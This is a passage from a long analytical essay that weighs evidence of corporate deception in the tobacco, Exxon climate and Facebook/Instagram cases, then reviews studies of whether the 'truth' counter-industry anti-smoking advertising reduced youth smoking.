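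When the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, it gave three grounds for finding that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects: any reasonable manufacturer would foresee that people would smoke for those effects, most smokers did so, and the companies' own research and memos showed that they designed cigarettes with those effects in mind. Only the last ground required internal documents. In one from 1972, Philip Morris researcher William Dunn suggested thinking of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA this authority, without deciding whether the agency had proved intent.

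Kessler's argument did not require proof that anyone had lied. A manufacturer that printed "contains an addictive drug" on every packet would still have intended to affect smokers' bodies. His evidence supports a charge of deception only alongside the companies' public statements, such as the seven executives' testimony.

Williams had copied one company's papers. Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry, which ended in a settlement in May 1998, produced roughly 35 million pages from several companies. The state got them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. The companies tried to withhold many papers as confidential communications with their lawyers. The judge ordered the release of tens of thousands of them, after finding evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud. By 2014 researchers had based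 almost 800 publications on the industry's documents, according to Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*

In 1954 tobacco manufacturers published a statement in more than 400 newspapers saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health". Four years later three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories, including the industry's own, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The companies kept saying for decades that nobody had proved it. Those denials are better evidence of deception than the 1954 statement, which some of its signatories may have believed.

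Tobacco industry files also contain some evidence about delay. In 1972 Fred Panzer, who worked for the industry's lobby group, described its strategy of the previous twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He called it a brilliantly conceived holding strategy but complained that it was no longer enough. His account is good evidence of what the industry was trying to do but poor evidence of how well it succeeded, because lobbyists have reason to praise their own work and Panzer was arguing for a new plan.

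Savell and colleagues reviewed 48 articles on how the tobacco industry tried to influence marketing rules between 1990 and 2013. They counted 23 cases of direct lobbying and 18 in which companies promoted voluntary codes. The companies argued that a rule would infringe their legal rights in 20 cases and that its benefits were unproven in 10. They disputed the health effects of smoking in only one. The review did not measure how far these attempts delayed policy. Its figures suggest that by the 1990s most of the obstruction no longer depended on lying about disease. When a company delays a law by threatening to sue, its deception may have played no part in the delay.

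### What Exxon's scientists wrote and what its advertisements said

In 2015, InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times*, which worked with Columbia University's journalism school, reported that Exxon's scientists had warned its executives about global warming since 1977. In July 1977, the scientist James Black briefed Exxon's management committee on the greenhouse effect. He later showed the committee a projection that assumed carbon dioxide would double by 2050.

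The company accused the reporters of choosing quotations to suit their story, and it published some of the documents itself. "Read the documents," it said, "and make up your own mind." Two Harvard researchers, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, took up the challenge, as they described in *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*.

The accusation of selective quotation was worth testing, because quoting a single statement from a document could make Exxon look either ignorant or certain. A 1982 Exxon briefing, for example, contains the sentence "There is currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but also an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. The two statements are consistent, since the scientists expected warming that nobody could yet detect.

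Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)*, tried to avoid this by classifying all 187 relevant documents they could get. These included internal documents, scientific papers and "advertorials", advertisements written like opinion columns, which Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in *The New York Times*. Supran and Oreskes noted each passage that acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by people, then gave each document an overall position.

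They also tried not to penalise doubts that were reasonable when written. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first concluded in 1990 that warming was real and in 1995 that people were causing it. Supran and Oreskes therefore excused doubt about the warming itself up to 1990, and doubt about its cause up to 1995. One of them classified all the documents. Both independently classified a random 36, and they agreed on the overall position of 89 per cent of these.

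| Kind of document | Years | Documents that took a position | Share of those acknowledging human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1977–1995 | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed | 1982–2014 | 47 of 72 | 83% |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 26 of 36 | 12% |

Eighty-one per cent of the advertorials that took a position expressed doubt. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto treaty on emissions, Mobil told readers that "the science of climate change is too uncertain" to justify a plan that could wreck economies.

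The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, 11 of 18 documents contained both acknowledgement and doubt of human-caused warming, three contained only acknowledgement and four only doubt. So Exxon's private papers from the early 1980s show that its scientists thought warming was likely and kept listing what they did not know, much as university scientists did at the time. The papers do not show that the company was certain of disaster in 1980.

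Exxon's scientists published dozens of papers and contributed to IPCC reports, so the company didn't hide its research, at least in the sense the slogan suggests. Supran and Oreskes concluded that it had advanced climate science, not suppressed it. They repeated this in their Los Angeles Times article *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), where they complained that the company was rebutting an accusation they had never made. They accused it of telling scientists one thing and the public another. The advertorials cost about $31,000 each in 2016 money and reached millions of readers, while half of the company's peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer.

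Some advertorials went beyond selective emphasis. In 2000 ExxonMobil printed a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, under the title "Unsettled Science". Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use of it "very misleading", because one patch of ocean cannot represent the planet. One such graph is stronger evidence of deception than a dozen advertisements complaining about the cost of the Kyoto treaty, because a company may honestly think that a treaty is too expensive. Supran and Oreskes counted such complaints separately, as doubt that climate change could be solved, and found this doubt, much of it political argument, in 64 per cent of the advertorials.

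### Exxon's objections

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study, and filed her critique in a Texas court. She said the researchers had made up their minds years earlier and that one had said so on Twitter in 2015, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. She argued that people who classify documents should ideally not know what the study is trying to show, whereas these coders "were as non-blind as could be imagined" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*). She also objected that the study had no data on how the public received the advertisements.

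Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, disputed the study in the journal that had published it. In *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Swarup, 2020), he cited Neuendorf's review. He also objected that the researchers had looked at fewer than 3 per cent of the company's advertorials in the newspaper and had blurred the distinction between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999.

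Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, pointed out that Swarup had not disclosed that the company paid Neuendorf. They said most of the advertorials were about other subjects, so only a small share could have been relevant. In a 2020 addendum, they searched 1,448 advertisements and found 61 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused. Of those published between 1989 and 2004, the years of the original sample, 72 per cent expressed doubt. The share for all years was lower, at 51 per cent, because many later advertisements acknowledged warming indirectly, usually by discussing how to reduce emissions.

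They described the new results as reinforcing the old ones. The contrast with the company's scientific papers was still far too large to be chance. But the share of advertisements expressing doubt fell from 81 to 72 per cent for the same years, so Swarup's complaint about the sample had some merit, though it didn't change the conclusion.

ExxonMobil's money doesn't make Neuendorf wrong, and the point about the coders remains fair. Both researchers expected to find a discrepancy, and Oreskes had helped to organise the La Jolla workshop. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which had campaigned against Exxon, helped to pay for the 2017 study. Agreement between two like-minded coders shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard could still be harsh. ExxonMobil could have paid someone to reclassify the documents blind, which would have been more useful than a list of flaws in the original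 study.

She is right that data on public reception are missing, but this matters only for the claim that the advertisements delayed climate policy. Researchers can show that an advertisement was misleading by comparing it with the evidence, whether or not any reader believed it. To show that it caused delay, they would need to know what readers and politicians would otherwise have done. In July 1997, before much of Mobil's campaign against the Kyoto treaty had run, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Oil companies had lobbied for years by then, but so had trade unions and coal states, and senators also had their own reasons for voting as they did.

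The most serious objection is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Most of the internal documents came from Exxon, and the advertorials before the merger came from Mobil. If one company knew something and another said the opposite, neither necessarily lied. Supran and Oreskes answered by citing a 1983 report in which Mobil's staff discussed warming of 3 to 6°F from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a possible sea level rise of 15 to 20 feet and the risk of restrictions on fossil fuels. In 1995 Mobil also co-wrote an industry coalition's primer that described the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that scientists did not know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming.

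They also argued that the merged company inherited responsibility for both parent companies. That may be true of legal liability, but buying a company that lied doesn't mean the buyer lied. The better evidence against ExxonMobil is what it published after the merger, when the same firm had both Exxon's scientists and the advertising budget.

### How accurate the projections were

Supran and Oreskes returned to the files in 2023 with Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, they collected every temperature projection that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. Twelve came from models that Exxon's own scientists had built or run, mostly with academic partners.

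The researchers first compared each projection's rate of warming over time with the rate later recorded. Even a good model can get this rate wrong if people burn more fuel than expected, so they also compared the warming for a given increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections matched the later record, depending on the measure and on whether several scenarios from one graph counted separately. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for academic and government models of the same era.

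They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent means a perfect match and zero means no better than a forecast of no warming. On the first comparison, Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent and independent scientists' projections averaged 69. The forecasts that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66. Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

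In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the result the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim to have been falsely accused. The result does settle whether the company had good information. But hindsight makes the projections look more like knowledge than they were. In 1982 nobody could know which projections would turn out right, and the earliest one in the collection predicted too much warming. And if Exxon knew about as much as university scientists did, it had no great secret, because anyone with access to a good library could have learned most of what it knew.

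The projections matter more for the charge of deception. None of the company's scientists had suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. Yet Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had led to "any significant global warming". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". Supran and colleagues also found that company studies had estimated how much carbon people could still emit while keeping warming below 2°C, a calculation similar to the one Bill McKibben later used in his essay. The researchers knew of no time the company had warned investors about that limit.

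Supran and Oreskes were open about having given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and having supported campaigns to sell oil shares. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* acknowledged a similar interest, noting that the 2017 study had lent academic weight to the site's own reporting. Readers who distrust the researchers and the site can still check the projections against temperature records, because the graphs and the records are public.

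### The Instagram survey

Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents before she left the company in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* published the first stories based on them that September. One slide from 2019 became famous: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide drew on a survey of more than 20,000 Instagram users in several countries. The survey covered a dozen problems, such as loneliness, anxiety and unhappiness with their bodies. Users who reported a recent problem then said whether Instagram had made it better or worse, or had made no difference. Among teenage girls who reported trouble with body image, 32 per cent said Instagram had made it worse.

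The slide's headline omitted that condition. If, for example, 400 girls in a group of 1,000 had recently felt bad about their bodies, the survey's result would mean that 128 of them blamed Instagram for making it worse, which is about one in eight of the whole group, not one in three. The company correctly made this point in its reply. It added that most of the girls with body-image trouble had said Instagram helped or made no difference, and that on the other eleven problems more of the girls who struggled said it helped than said it hurt. It also stressed that some of its research had involved only 40 teenagers. This was true of a set of interviews and focus groups, but the body-image figure came from the large survey.

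This survey could not show the company or its critics how Instagram affected anyone, because it relied on what the girls thought the app had done to them and had no comparison group of girls who didn't use it. The girls could have been wrong in either direction. One might blame the app for unhappiness caused by a quarrel at school, and another might never notice that the app had made her unhappy.

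The survey does prove that Instagram's staff had told colleagues that many vulnerable girls said the product hurt them. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health when people used them to connect with others. That was true of some of the research but left out the rest. A parent who heard it would have formed a more favorable view of the apps' effects than the company's researchers had.

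Zuckerberg replied to Haugen by asking why a company that wanted to ignore research would set up a large research programme. Exxon had made much the same argument when it listed more than 50 of its scientists' articles. The answer to both is that a company can do honest research and still misdescribe it to the public. Facebook was less open than Exxon, because it had kept these findings inside the company. But its findings were far weaker, because they relied on asking teenagers how they felt, while Exxon's scientists were working with well-understood physics.

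Stronger evidence may have come out in November 2025, when a federal court in California unsealed a brief by school districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta, formerly Facebook, and other social media companies. According to the brief, Meta had worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta then ended the project and did not publish the results. They quoted one employee who feared that staying silent would look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

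Unlike the Instagram survey, an experiment of this kind can measure cause, but its weakness is that participants know they have quit and may expect to feel better. Independent researchers who ran similar experiments have mostly found small effects and still argue about them. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were relying on cherry-picked quotations. A brief is one side's argument, and the plaintiffs had every reason to choose the most damaging sentences they could find.

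In February 2026 the court released parts of a deposition, or sworn interview, of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Lawyers had asked him about a 2021 survey in which nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram. Meta replied that these were users' own reports and that nobody had checked the posts. That objection is weaker here than it was for body image, because teenagers can report fairly reliably whether they have seen a nude image. However, the survey does not show how seeing the images affected them.

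### From some employees to the company

With enough documents, a lawyer can find an employee who said almost anything. If one page in 100,000 contains an alarming remark by someone uninformed, Minnesota's 35 million pages would contain 350 such remarks. Classifying a whole collection, as Supran and Oreskes did, is a good defence against this, but theirs was only partial because journalists, archivists or the company had already selected their 32 internal documents for publication.

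A junior researcher's memo shows what that researcher thought. To conclude that the company intended to deceive people, we need to know that someone with authority over its statements received the information, believed it, and then approved a statement designed to leave the public thinking otherwise. A company can fail to act on a correct warning without intending to deceive anyone, for example because it received twenty warnings that month and the other nineteen were wrong.

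Courts have also struggled to decide when a company knew something. When the tobacco companies appealed against the 2006 fraud ruling, they argued that the judge had found intent to defraud by combining what different employees knew, even though no single employee need have had that intent. The appeal court also doubted this theory of "collective intent", but it upheld the ruling in 2009 because the evidence allowed the judge to infer that senior executives themselves had known their statements were false. Knowledge is easiest to show in the tobacco case, because Yeaman was the company's chief lawyer and Panzer described creating doubt as a strategy.

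Exxon's record is nearly as good on who knew, since Black briefed the management committee in person. The best evidence of intent is a 1988 memo that gave the company's position as to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. An honest scientist might have given the same advice in 1988, two years before the first IPCC report, but it is much harder to defend the company for still following it in 2000. There is therefore a strong case that, from the late 1990s onwards, ExxonMobil's leaders meant the public to be less sure than their own scientists were. The files do not show that anyone at Exxon wanted a hotter planet, but the charge of deception concerns what the leaders wanted people to believe.

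Some laws require less than this. Kessler argued that the FDA could infer intent from what any reasonable manufacturer would foresee, and a plaintiff suing for negligence only has to show that the company was careless. Campaigners who say a company "knew" often have enough evidence to show negligence but speak as if they had proved fraud.

Relying on internal files also puts companies that study the harm their products do at a disadvantage, because their research becomes evidence against them, while rivals that did no research have none to hand over. Zuckerberg's question about his research programme was self-serving, but executives elsewhere will have noticed what happened to his company after it ran one. A court can partly correct for this by also treating a decision not to investigate as evidence, if the company had good reason to suspect a problem.

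For Meta, the inference is still in dispute. Its researchers found signs of harm and some of them were alarmed, but the plaintiffs need to show why managers stopped Project Mercury. Meta's explanation that the method was flawed would be believable if managers had criticised it before they saw the results, but much harder to accept if they had approved the method and discovered its flaws only when the results came back bad.

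## What advertising against the tobacco industry did to smoking

Campaigners who can prove that a company lied still don't know whether publicizing the lie will change people's behavior. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for smoking, because American states and a national foundation paid for years of advertising about cigarette makers' conduct and for research measuring its effects.

Anti-smoking campaigners call the strategy industry denormalisation, which means showing the public that tobacco companies are not a normal, legitimate business. They distinguish it from denormalising smoking itself, which can leave smokers feeling stigmatised. *Tobacco Industry Denormalization*, a web page by the Canadian campaign group the Non-Smokers' Rights Association, lists a report called "What Do the Smoke Folk Have in Common with Organized Crime?" The strategy's most visible form is counter-industry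 advertising, which attacks the manufacturer's conduct instead of warning about the product.

### From California to a national campaign

California began advertising against the tobacco industry in 1990, with money from a new cigarette tax. In its best-known television advertisement, an actor playing a tobacco executive tells colleagues in a smoky boardroom that the industry needs thousands of new customers every day to replace those who quit or die. Smoking in California fell over the following years, but the tax had made cigarettes more expensive and the state was also paying for local programmes, so nobody can say how much the advertisements contributed. For that reason, Malone, Grundy and Bero (2012) reluctantly left California out of the main review of this research, *Tobacco industry denormalisation as a tobacco control intervention*.

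Florida's health department launched its "truth" campaign in April 1998, aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds. Its advertisements showed teenagers confronting the tobacco industry, and youth smoking in the state dropped sharply. Two years into the campaign, young Floridians were less likely than their national counterparts to have smoked in the past month, or ever. Within a year of the launch, teenagers who had stayed non-smokers were 2.3 times as likely as those who had started to say the message about industry manipulation had influenced them "a lot". That is much weaker evidence of the campaign's effect, because teenagers who have just started smoking are unlikely to say an anti-smoking message influenced them.

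Florida later ended the campaign, which gave researchers another way to test its effect. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign in Florida* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six telephone surveys from 1998 to 2001 with two from after the campaign, each of about 1,800 teenagers. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or older. The rise is consistent with the advertisements having held smoking down, though the delay counts somewhat against this. By then, Florida's teenagers could also still see "truth" advertisements from a national version of the campaign.

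The American Legacy Foundation, a charity created by the 1998 tobacco settlement, had launched the national campaign in February 2000. One of its television advertisements, "Shredder", opens outside an office building with the caption "Outside a major tobacco company." Two young people with megaphones offer the staff a huge wood chipper, the Shredder 2000, to destroy their embarrassing reports. They read a line from a 1981 report, "Today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer", and feed the report into the machine, followed by a filing cabinet, a briefcase and a computer.

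The foundation was trying to reach teenagers who like to defy authority, because they are the most likely to start smoking. A warning from an adult gives them another reason to smoke, so nobody in "Shredder" tells the viewer not to. Instead, the advertisement presents tobacco executives, who have been studying teenagers as future customers, as the authority to defy, and the people with megaphones as the rebels. The foundation also marketed "truth" as a youth brand, like Nike or Sprite, with its own T-shirts and stickers.

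The Delaware Supreme Court (2006), which later ruled on the advertisements, cited a 1998 article by Lisa Goldman and Stanton Glantz as the research behind this approach. The article, whose co-author Glantz later attended the La Jolla workshop, concluded that messages about industry manipulation were among the most effective. It relied largely on focus groups, which can show which advertisements teenagers like and talk about, but not whether those teenagers go on to smoke.

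The national "truth" advertisements attacked tobacco companies, but they also publicised the harm smoking does to health. In "Body Bags", young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent one day's deaths from smoking. Piling them there blamed the company, but the advertisement's main fact was about health. *US campaign contributes to 7% fall in smoking among teenagers*, a *BMJ* news report (Gottlieb, 2005), described "truth" as a campaign that emphasised the health effects of tobacco. So a study can find that "truth" worked without showing that blaming the industry was the reason.

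### Comparing people who remembered the advertisements

*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) used two telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one from before the national launch of the "truth" campaign and one from ten months afterwards. The researchers also asked about "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign that Philip Morris ran from 1998 to 2002, in which wholesome teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. They found that teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes. Those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements generally did not, and they were more open to smoking.

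Philip Morris may not have been trying very hard to reduce teenage smoking. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents* ranked one of the company's advertisements among the least effective it tested, and cites internal documents suggesting that the company designed such campaigns mainly as public relations. Tobacco companies counted media coverage and tracked their own image, but never checked whether fewer teenagers smoked. "Truth" could therefore outperform a campaign like that without being very effective, and the comparison doesn't show which part of "truth" made the difference.

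The foundation also had an interest in the outcome. Its president, Cheryl Healton, was second author on the 2002 study, and Malone and colleagues counted 12 foundation-funded evaluations of the national campaign. Independent survey organisations collected most of the data, which makes outright distortion unlikely, but more studies by people with no stake in the results would still be welcome.

Surveys like these also depend on memory, and teenagers who already dislike smoking may remember advertisements against it because they pay more attention to them. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, reduced this problem by following the same students from 2000 to 2002. Among those who did not smoke at the start, the odds of becoming a smoker were 25 per cent lower for students who recalled seeing "truth" often than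 for those who recalled it rarely or never. Frequent recall of Philip Morris's campaign was associated with higher odds of intending to smoke "soon", but not with the other four measures of intention or with starting to smoke.

Davis and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in these results. Fewer than half of the 34,740 students completed all three surveys, and smokers were more likely to drop out. To compensate, the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of students who tended to drop out, which helps only if those who stayed resembled those who left. They also had no measure of how often students had seen the advertisements before the study began.

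The researchers also asked students about their beliefs, and the answers help to separate the effect of accusing the companies from that of warning about health. Among students who had tried smoking or were open to it, frequent recall of "truth" raised the odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start by 29 per cent. It raised the odds of believing that one in three people who start by 18 will die from smoking by 84 per cent, and more than doubled the odds of believing that a pack a day is harmful. These students were the closest to the campaign's intended audience, and their belief about the companies changed less than their beliefs about health. Among students at lower risk, frequent recall at least doubled the odds of holding each belief.

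### Comparing places that got more and less advertising

Researchers can measure how much advertising reached each area instead of relying on people's memory of it. The advertising trade measures this in gross rating points, calculated by multiplying the percentage of the audience reached by the number of times each person is reached. If 80 per cent of the teenagers in a city could have seen an advertisement five times each, the city received 400 points. If the advertisements work, smoking should fall most in the places with the most points. Researchers call this a dose-response design because it resembles giving patients different amounts of a drug.

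Comparing places with more and less advertising can mislead, because they also differ in other ways. The "Truth" campaign reached cities more than the countryside, and rural teenagers already smoked more than urban ones. Two invented areas illustrate the problem.

| Area | Advertising | Teenagers smoking in 1999 | Teenagers smoking in 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Heavy | 24% | 17% | 7 points |
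| Countryside | Light | 30% | 26% | 4 points |

Comparing smoking rates only in 2002 could overstate the effect of the advertisements. Smoking was nine points lower in the city that year, but it was already six points lower before the campaign began. The advertisements can explain at most the three points by which the gap widened, and they may not explain all of those. The city might have banned smoking in restaurants that year, or its teenagers might have been giving up cigarettes faster for reasons nobody measured.

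Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, applied the design to 210 television markets. They used an annual spring survey of roughly 50,000 American school students, and treated students surveyed from 1997 to 1999, before the campaign launched, as having received no dose. They adjusted for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, income, education and other differences between places.

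According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates prevention programmes, smoking among the students fell from 25.3 per cent in 1999 to 18.0 per cent in 2002. According to the researchers' model, it would have fallen only to 19.6 per cent without the campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounts for 1.6 points of the 7.3-point decline, or about 22 per cent of it, and the rest would have happened anyway. The campaign's share amounts to roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

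The timing supports the estimate, since the advertisements had little measurable effect a few months after the launch but a significant one by 2001, as exposure built up. Additional advertising also had less benefit at higher levels of exposure, as one would expect once most teenagers had understood the message. Still, the researchers could adjust only for factors they had measured, and CrimeSolutions rated the programme "Promising" and advised some caution.

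Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, followed the same people over time instead of comparing different students each year. They used a national survey that interviewed 8,904 people every year from 1997, when they were aged 12 to 17, until 2004. About 100 extra potential viewings per teenager, or 10,000 points of advertising, was associated with a 20 per cent lower risk of starting to smoke. Among 20-year-olds who had not smoked before, for example, 6.8 per cent started, compared with an estimated 8.5 per cent without the campaign.

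The researchers added up such differences and credited the campaign with 456,281 fewer smokers in its first four years. The estimate is not precise enough for the last few digits to mean anything. More seriously, they counted anyone who smoked a first cigarette as having started smoking, though many people who try one never become smokers. Later writers have tended to drop the distinction. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*, a study of the campaign's next phase, says that "truth" "prevented more than 450,000 youth from smoking".

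The foundation also once tried to vary the amount of advertising by experiment. The students in the study by Davis and colleagues came from seven communities, which were matched and then randomly assigned to get extra "truth" advertising or not. The two communities that got it received far more advertising, measured in rating points, but only modestly more of their students had noticed the campaign, and smoking did not differ significantly between communities. The researchers then compared individual students by what they remembered. With only seven communities, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't refute the other studies. But the lack of a significant difference still matters, because this design was the best able to rule out differences between places.

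Any effect may also wear off. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking Disparities among Young Adults*, which used data from 2002 to 2017, found no evidence that seeing more of these advertisements in the last year of school made people less likely to have started smoking by 19 or 20. This is compatible with a benefit at 14, but it suggests that some teenagers who avoided smoking because of the campaign may only have delayed it.

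Youth smoking kept falling as funding for the "truth" campaign shrank. By 2009 that funding was less than half its 2001 peak, yet the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who smoked fell from 23 per cent at the campaign's launch to 9 per cent in 2013.

Studies have reported comparable results for campaigns that don't attack the tobacco industry. The FDA's "The Real Cost", which began in 2014, showed teenagers what smoking does to their skin and teeth and how addiction takes away their control. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people and found that those who saw the advertisements often had about 30 per cent lower odds of starting to smoke. Other differences between those who saw more and fewer advertisements could have affected that result. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids quotes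 the Surgeon General's 2012 conclusion that well-funded anti-tobacco media campaigns reduce youth smoking. That conclusion covers campaigns that attack the industry as well as those that don't.

### Testing one message against another

Researchers can test whether the accusation itself works by randomly assigning some teenagers to see it and others to see a different message. Cornelia Pechmann, a marketing professor, led two of the best-known trials of this kind. In the first, published in 2003, she and her colleagues assigned students aged about 12 to 16 to watch one of eight kinds of anti-smoking advertisement or a control. Advertisements about the industry's conduct made the health risks seem more severe but did not reduce the students' intentions to smoke, whereas messages that made smoking look socially unattractive did.

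In 2006 Pechmann and Ellen Reibling reported a trial that tested nine sets of advertisements on ninth-graders in California. Three of the sets attacked the industry, and none of those lowered intentions to smoke. The only set that did showed young people seriously ill with diseases caused by tobacco, and it did not work on teenagers with conduct disorder, a pattern of persistent rule-breaking. That set also made students more hostile to the industry, apparently more so than the sets that attacked it.

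A Virginia trial with 16 groups of high school students gave a similar result. Advertisements showing smokers living miserable lives reduced intentions to smoke, but advertisements about the industry did not. Only 34 per cent of the students could identify the industry advertisements' message, so many may not have understood it.

Malone and colleagues thought the trials were too brief to show what a long campaign does. They noted that in Virginia the only kind of advertisement that worked was also the only kind the students remembered having seen before. Their objection is plausible, since a joke about a shredder may need a few viewings and some background knowledge. But the other messages in Pechmann's trials were given no more viewing time than the attacks on the industry, and some of them worked.

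A few experiments with adults had more favourable results. College students who saw counter-industry advertisements were twice as likely to intend to quit as those who saw advertisements about social norms. Researchers in Australia compared people who had watched *The Insider*, a film about tobacco industry deceit, with people who had watched *Erin Brockovich*, which has a similar plot about a different industry. Intentions to smoke fell among those who had watched *The Insider*, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers included people who had answered late. An advertisement about industry manipulation may have backfired when cinemas showed it before films, since smokers who saw it were more likely to say they would still be smoking a year later.

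The trials and the campaign evaluations don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different things. Pechmann isolated a message and measured what students said they intended to do. The "Truth" campaign combined the same kind of message with death tolls, humour, a fashionable brand and a very large budget, and teenagers watched it knowing that their friends were watching too. The campaign probably reduced youth smoking, but the evidence that it did so by blaming the industry is much weaker.

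### What people believe about the companies

Malone and colleagues reviewed 60 articles published up to 2010, reporting 56 studies, 46 of them American. The studies measured nine outcomes related to smoking. The reviewers found "robust" evidence that industry denormalisation makes people less likely to smoke or start smoking, and more likely to intend to quit. Results were mixed for intentions to smoke, young people's sense that they could do something about the industry, and views of regulation.

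"Robust" seems too strong for this evidence. Thirty-seven of the 56 studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they measured each person's beliefs and smoking only once. Such studies consistently find that people who think tobacco companies lie are less likely to smoke. But smokers have a motive to think better of the companies whose products they buy, so smoking may affect the belief as much as the belief affects smoking.

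One study in the review followed smokers in four countries and could partly check whether hostility to the industry leads people to quit. Smokers who thought badly of the industry at the start were no more likely to have quit by the second survey, but those whose opinion of it had worsened between the surveys were. Growing anger may have made them quit, or they may equally have found it easier to condemn the companies once they had stopped buying cigarettes. A study of US Air Force recruits, who have to stop smoking during basic training, gives more support to the idea that beliefs about the industry affect smoking. Recruits who had smoked were less likely to relapse afterwards if they agreed that the industry had been deceptive.

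More recent research has not settled the matter. *The profound effects of the denormalisation of smoking* (Hanley-Jones, Letcher and Wood, 2019), a chapter of an Australian reference work updated in March 2026, cites a 2018 study from Hong Kong. The study found the same kind of association, with less smoking among adolescents who regarded tobacco companies as manipulative and harmful. In Washington State, a school course on deceptive tobacco advertising changed students' attitudes but not how many of them smoked.

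People may think badly of tobacco companies without seeing them as abnormal. In one survey, three-quarters of Russian adults thought that tobacco companies definitely or possibly bribed politicians, but only a minority called the companies unethical. They saw bribery as normal for a Russian corporation. Campaigns that portray the companies as abnormal therefore depend on people expecting better of business.

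The strategy has purposes besides reducing smoking. Jarman (2019), in *The Milbank Quarterly*, credits it with helping activists win regulation around the world. Malone and colleagues argued that it passes what they called the "scream test", since the industry would be unlikely to attack a campaign so aggressively if the campaign did it no harm. But a company may sue over an advertisement that damages its reputation even if the company loses no customers.

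### Whether the advertisements were vilification

The tobacco companies had tried to prevent such attacks when they agreed to pay for the foundation. The 1998 settlement required the foundation's advertising to deal only with the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco. It also barred "any personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company, without defining either term.

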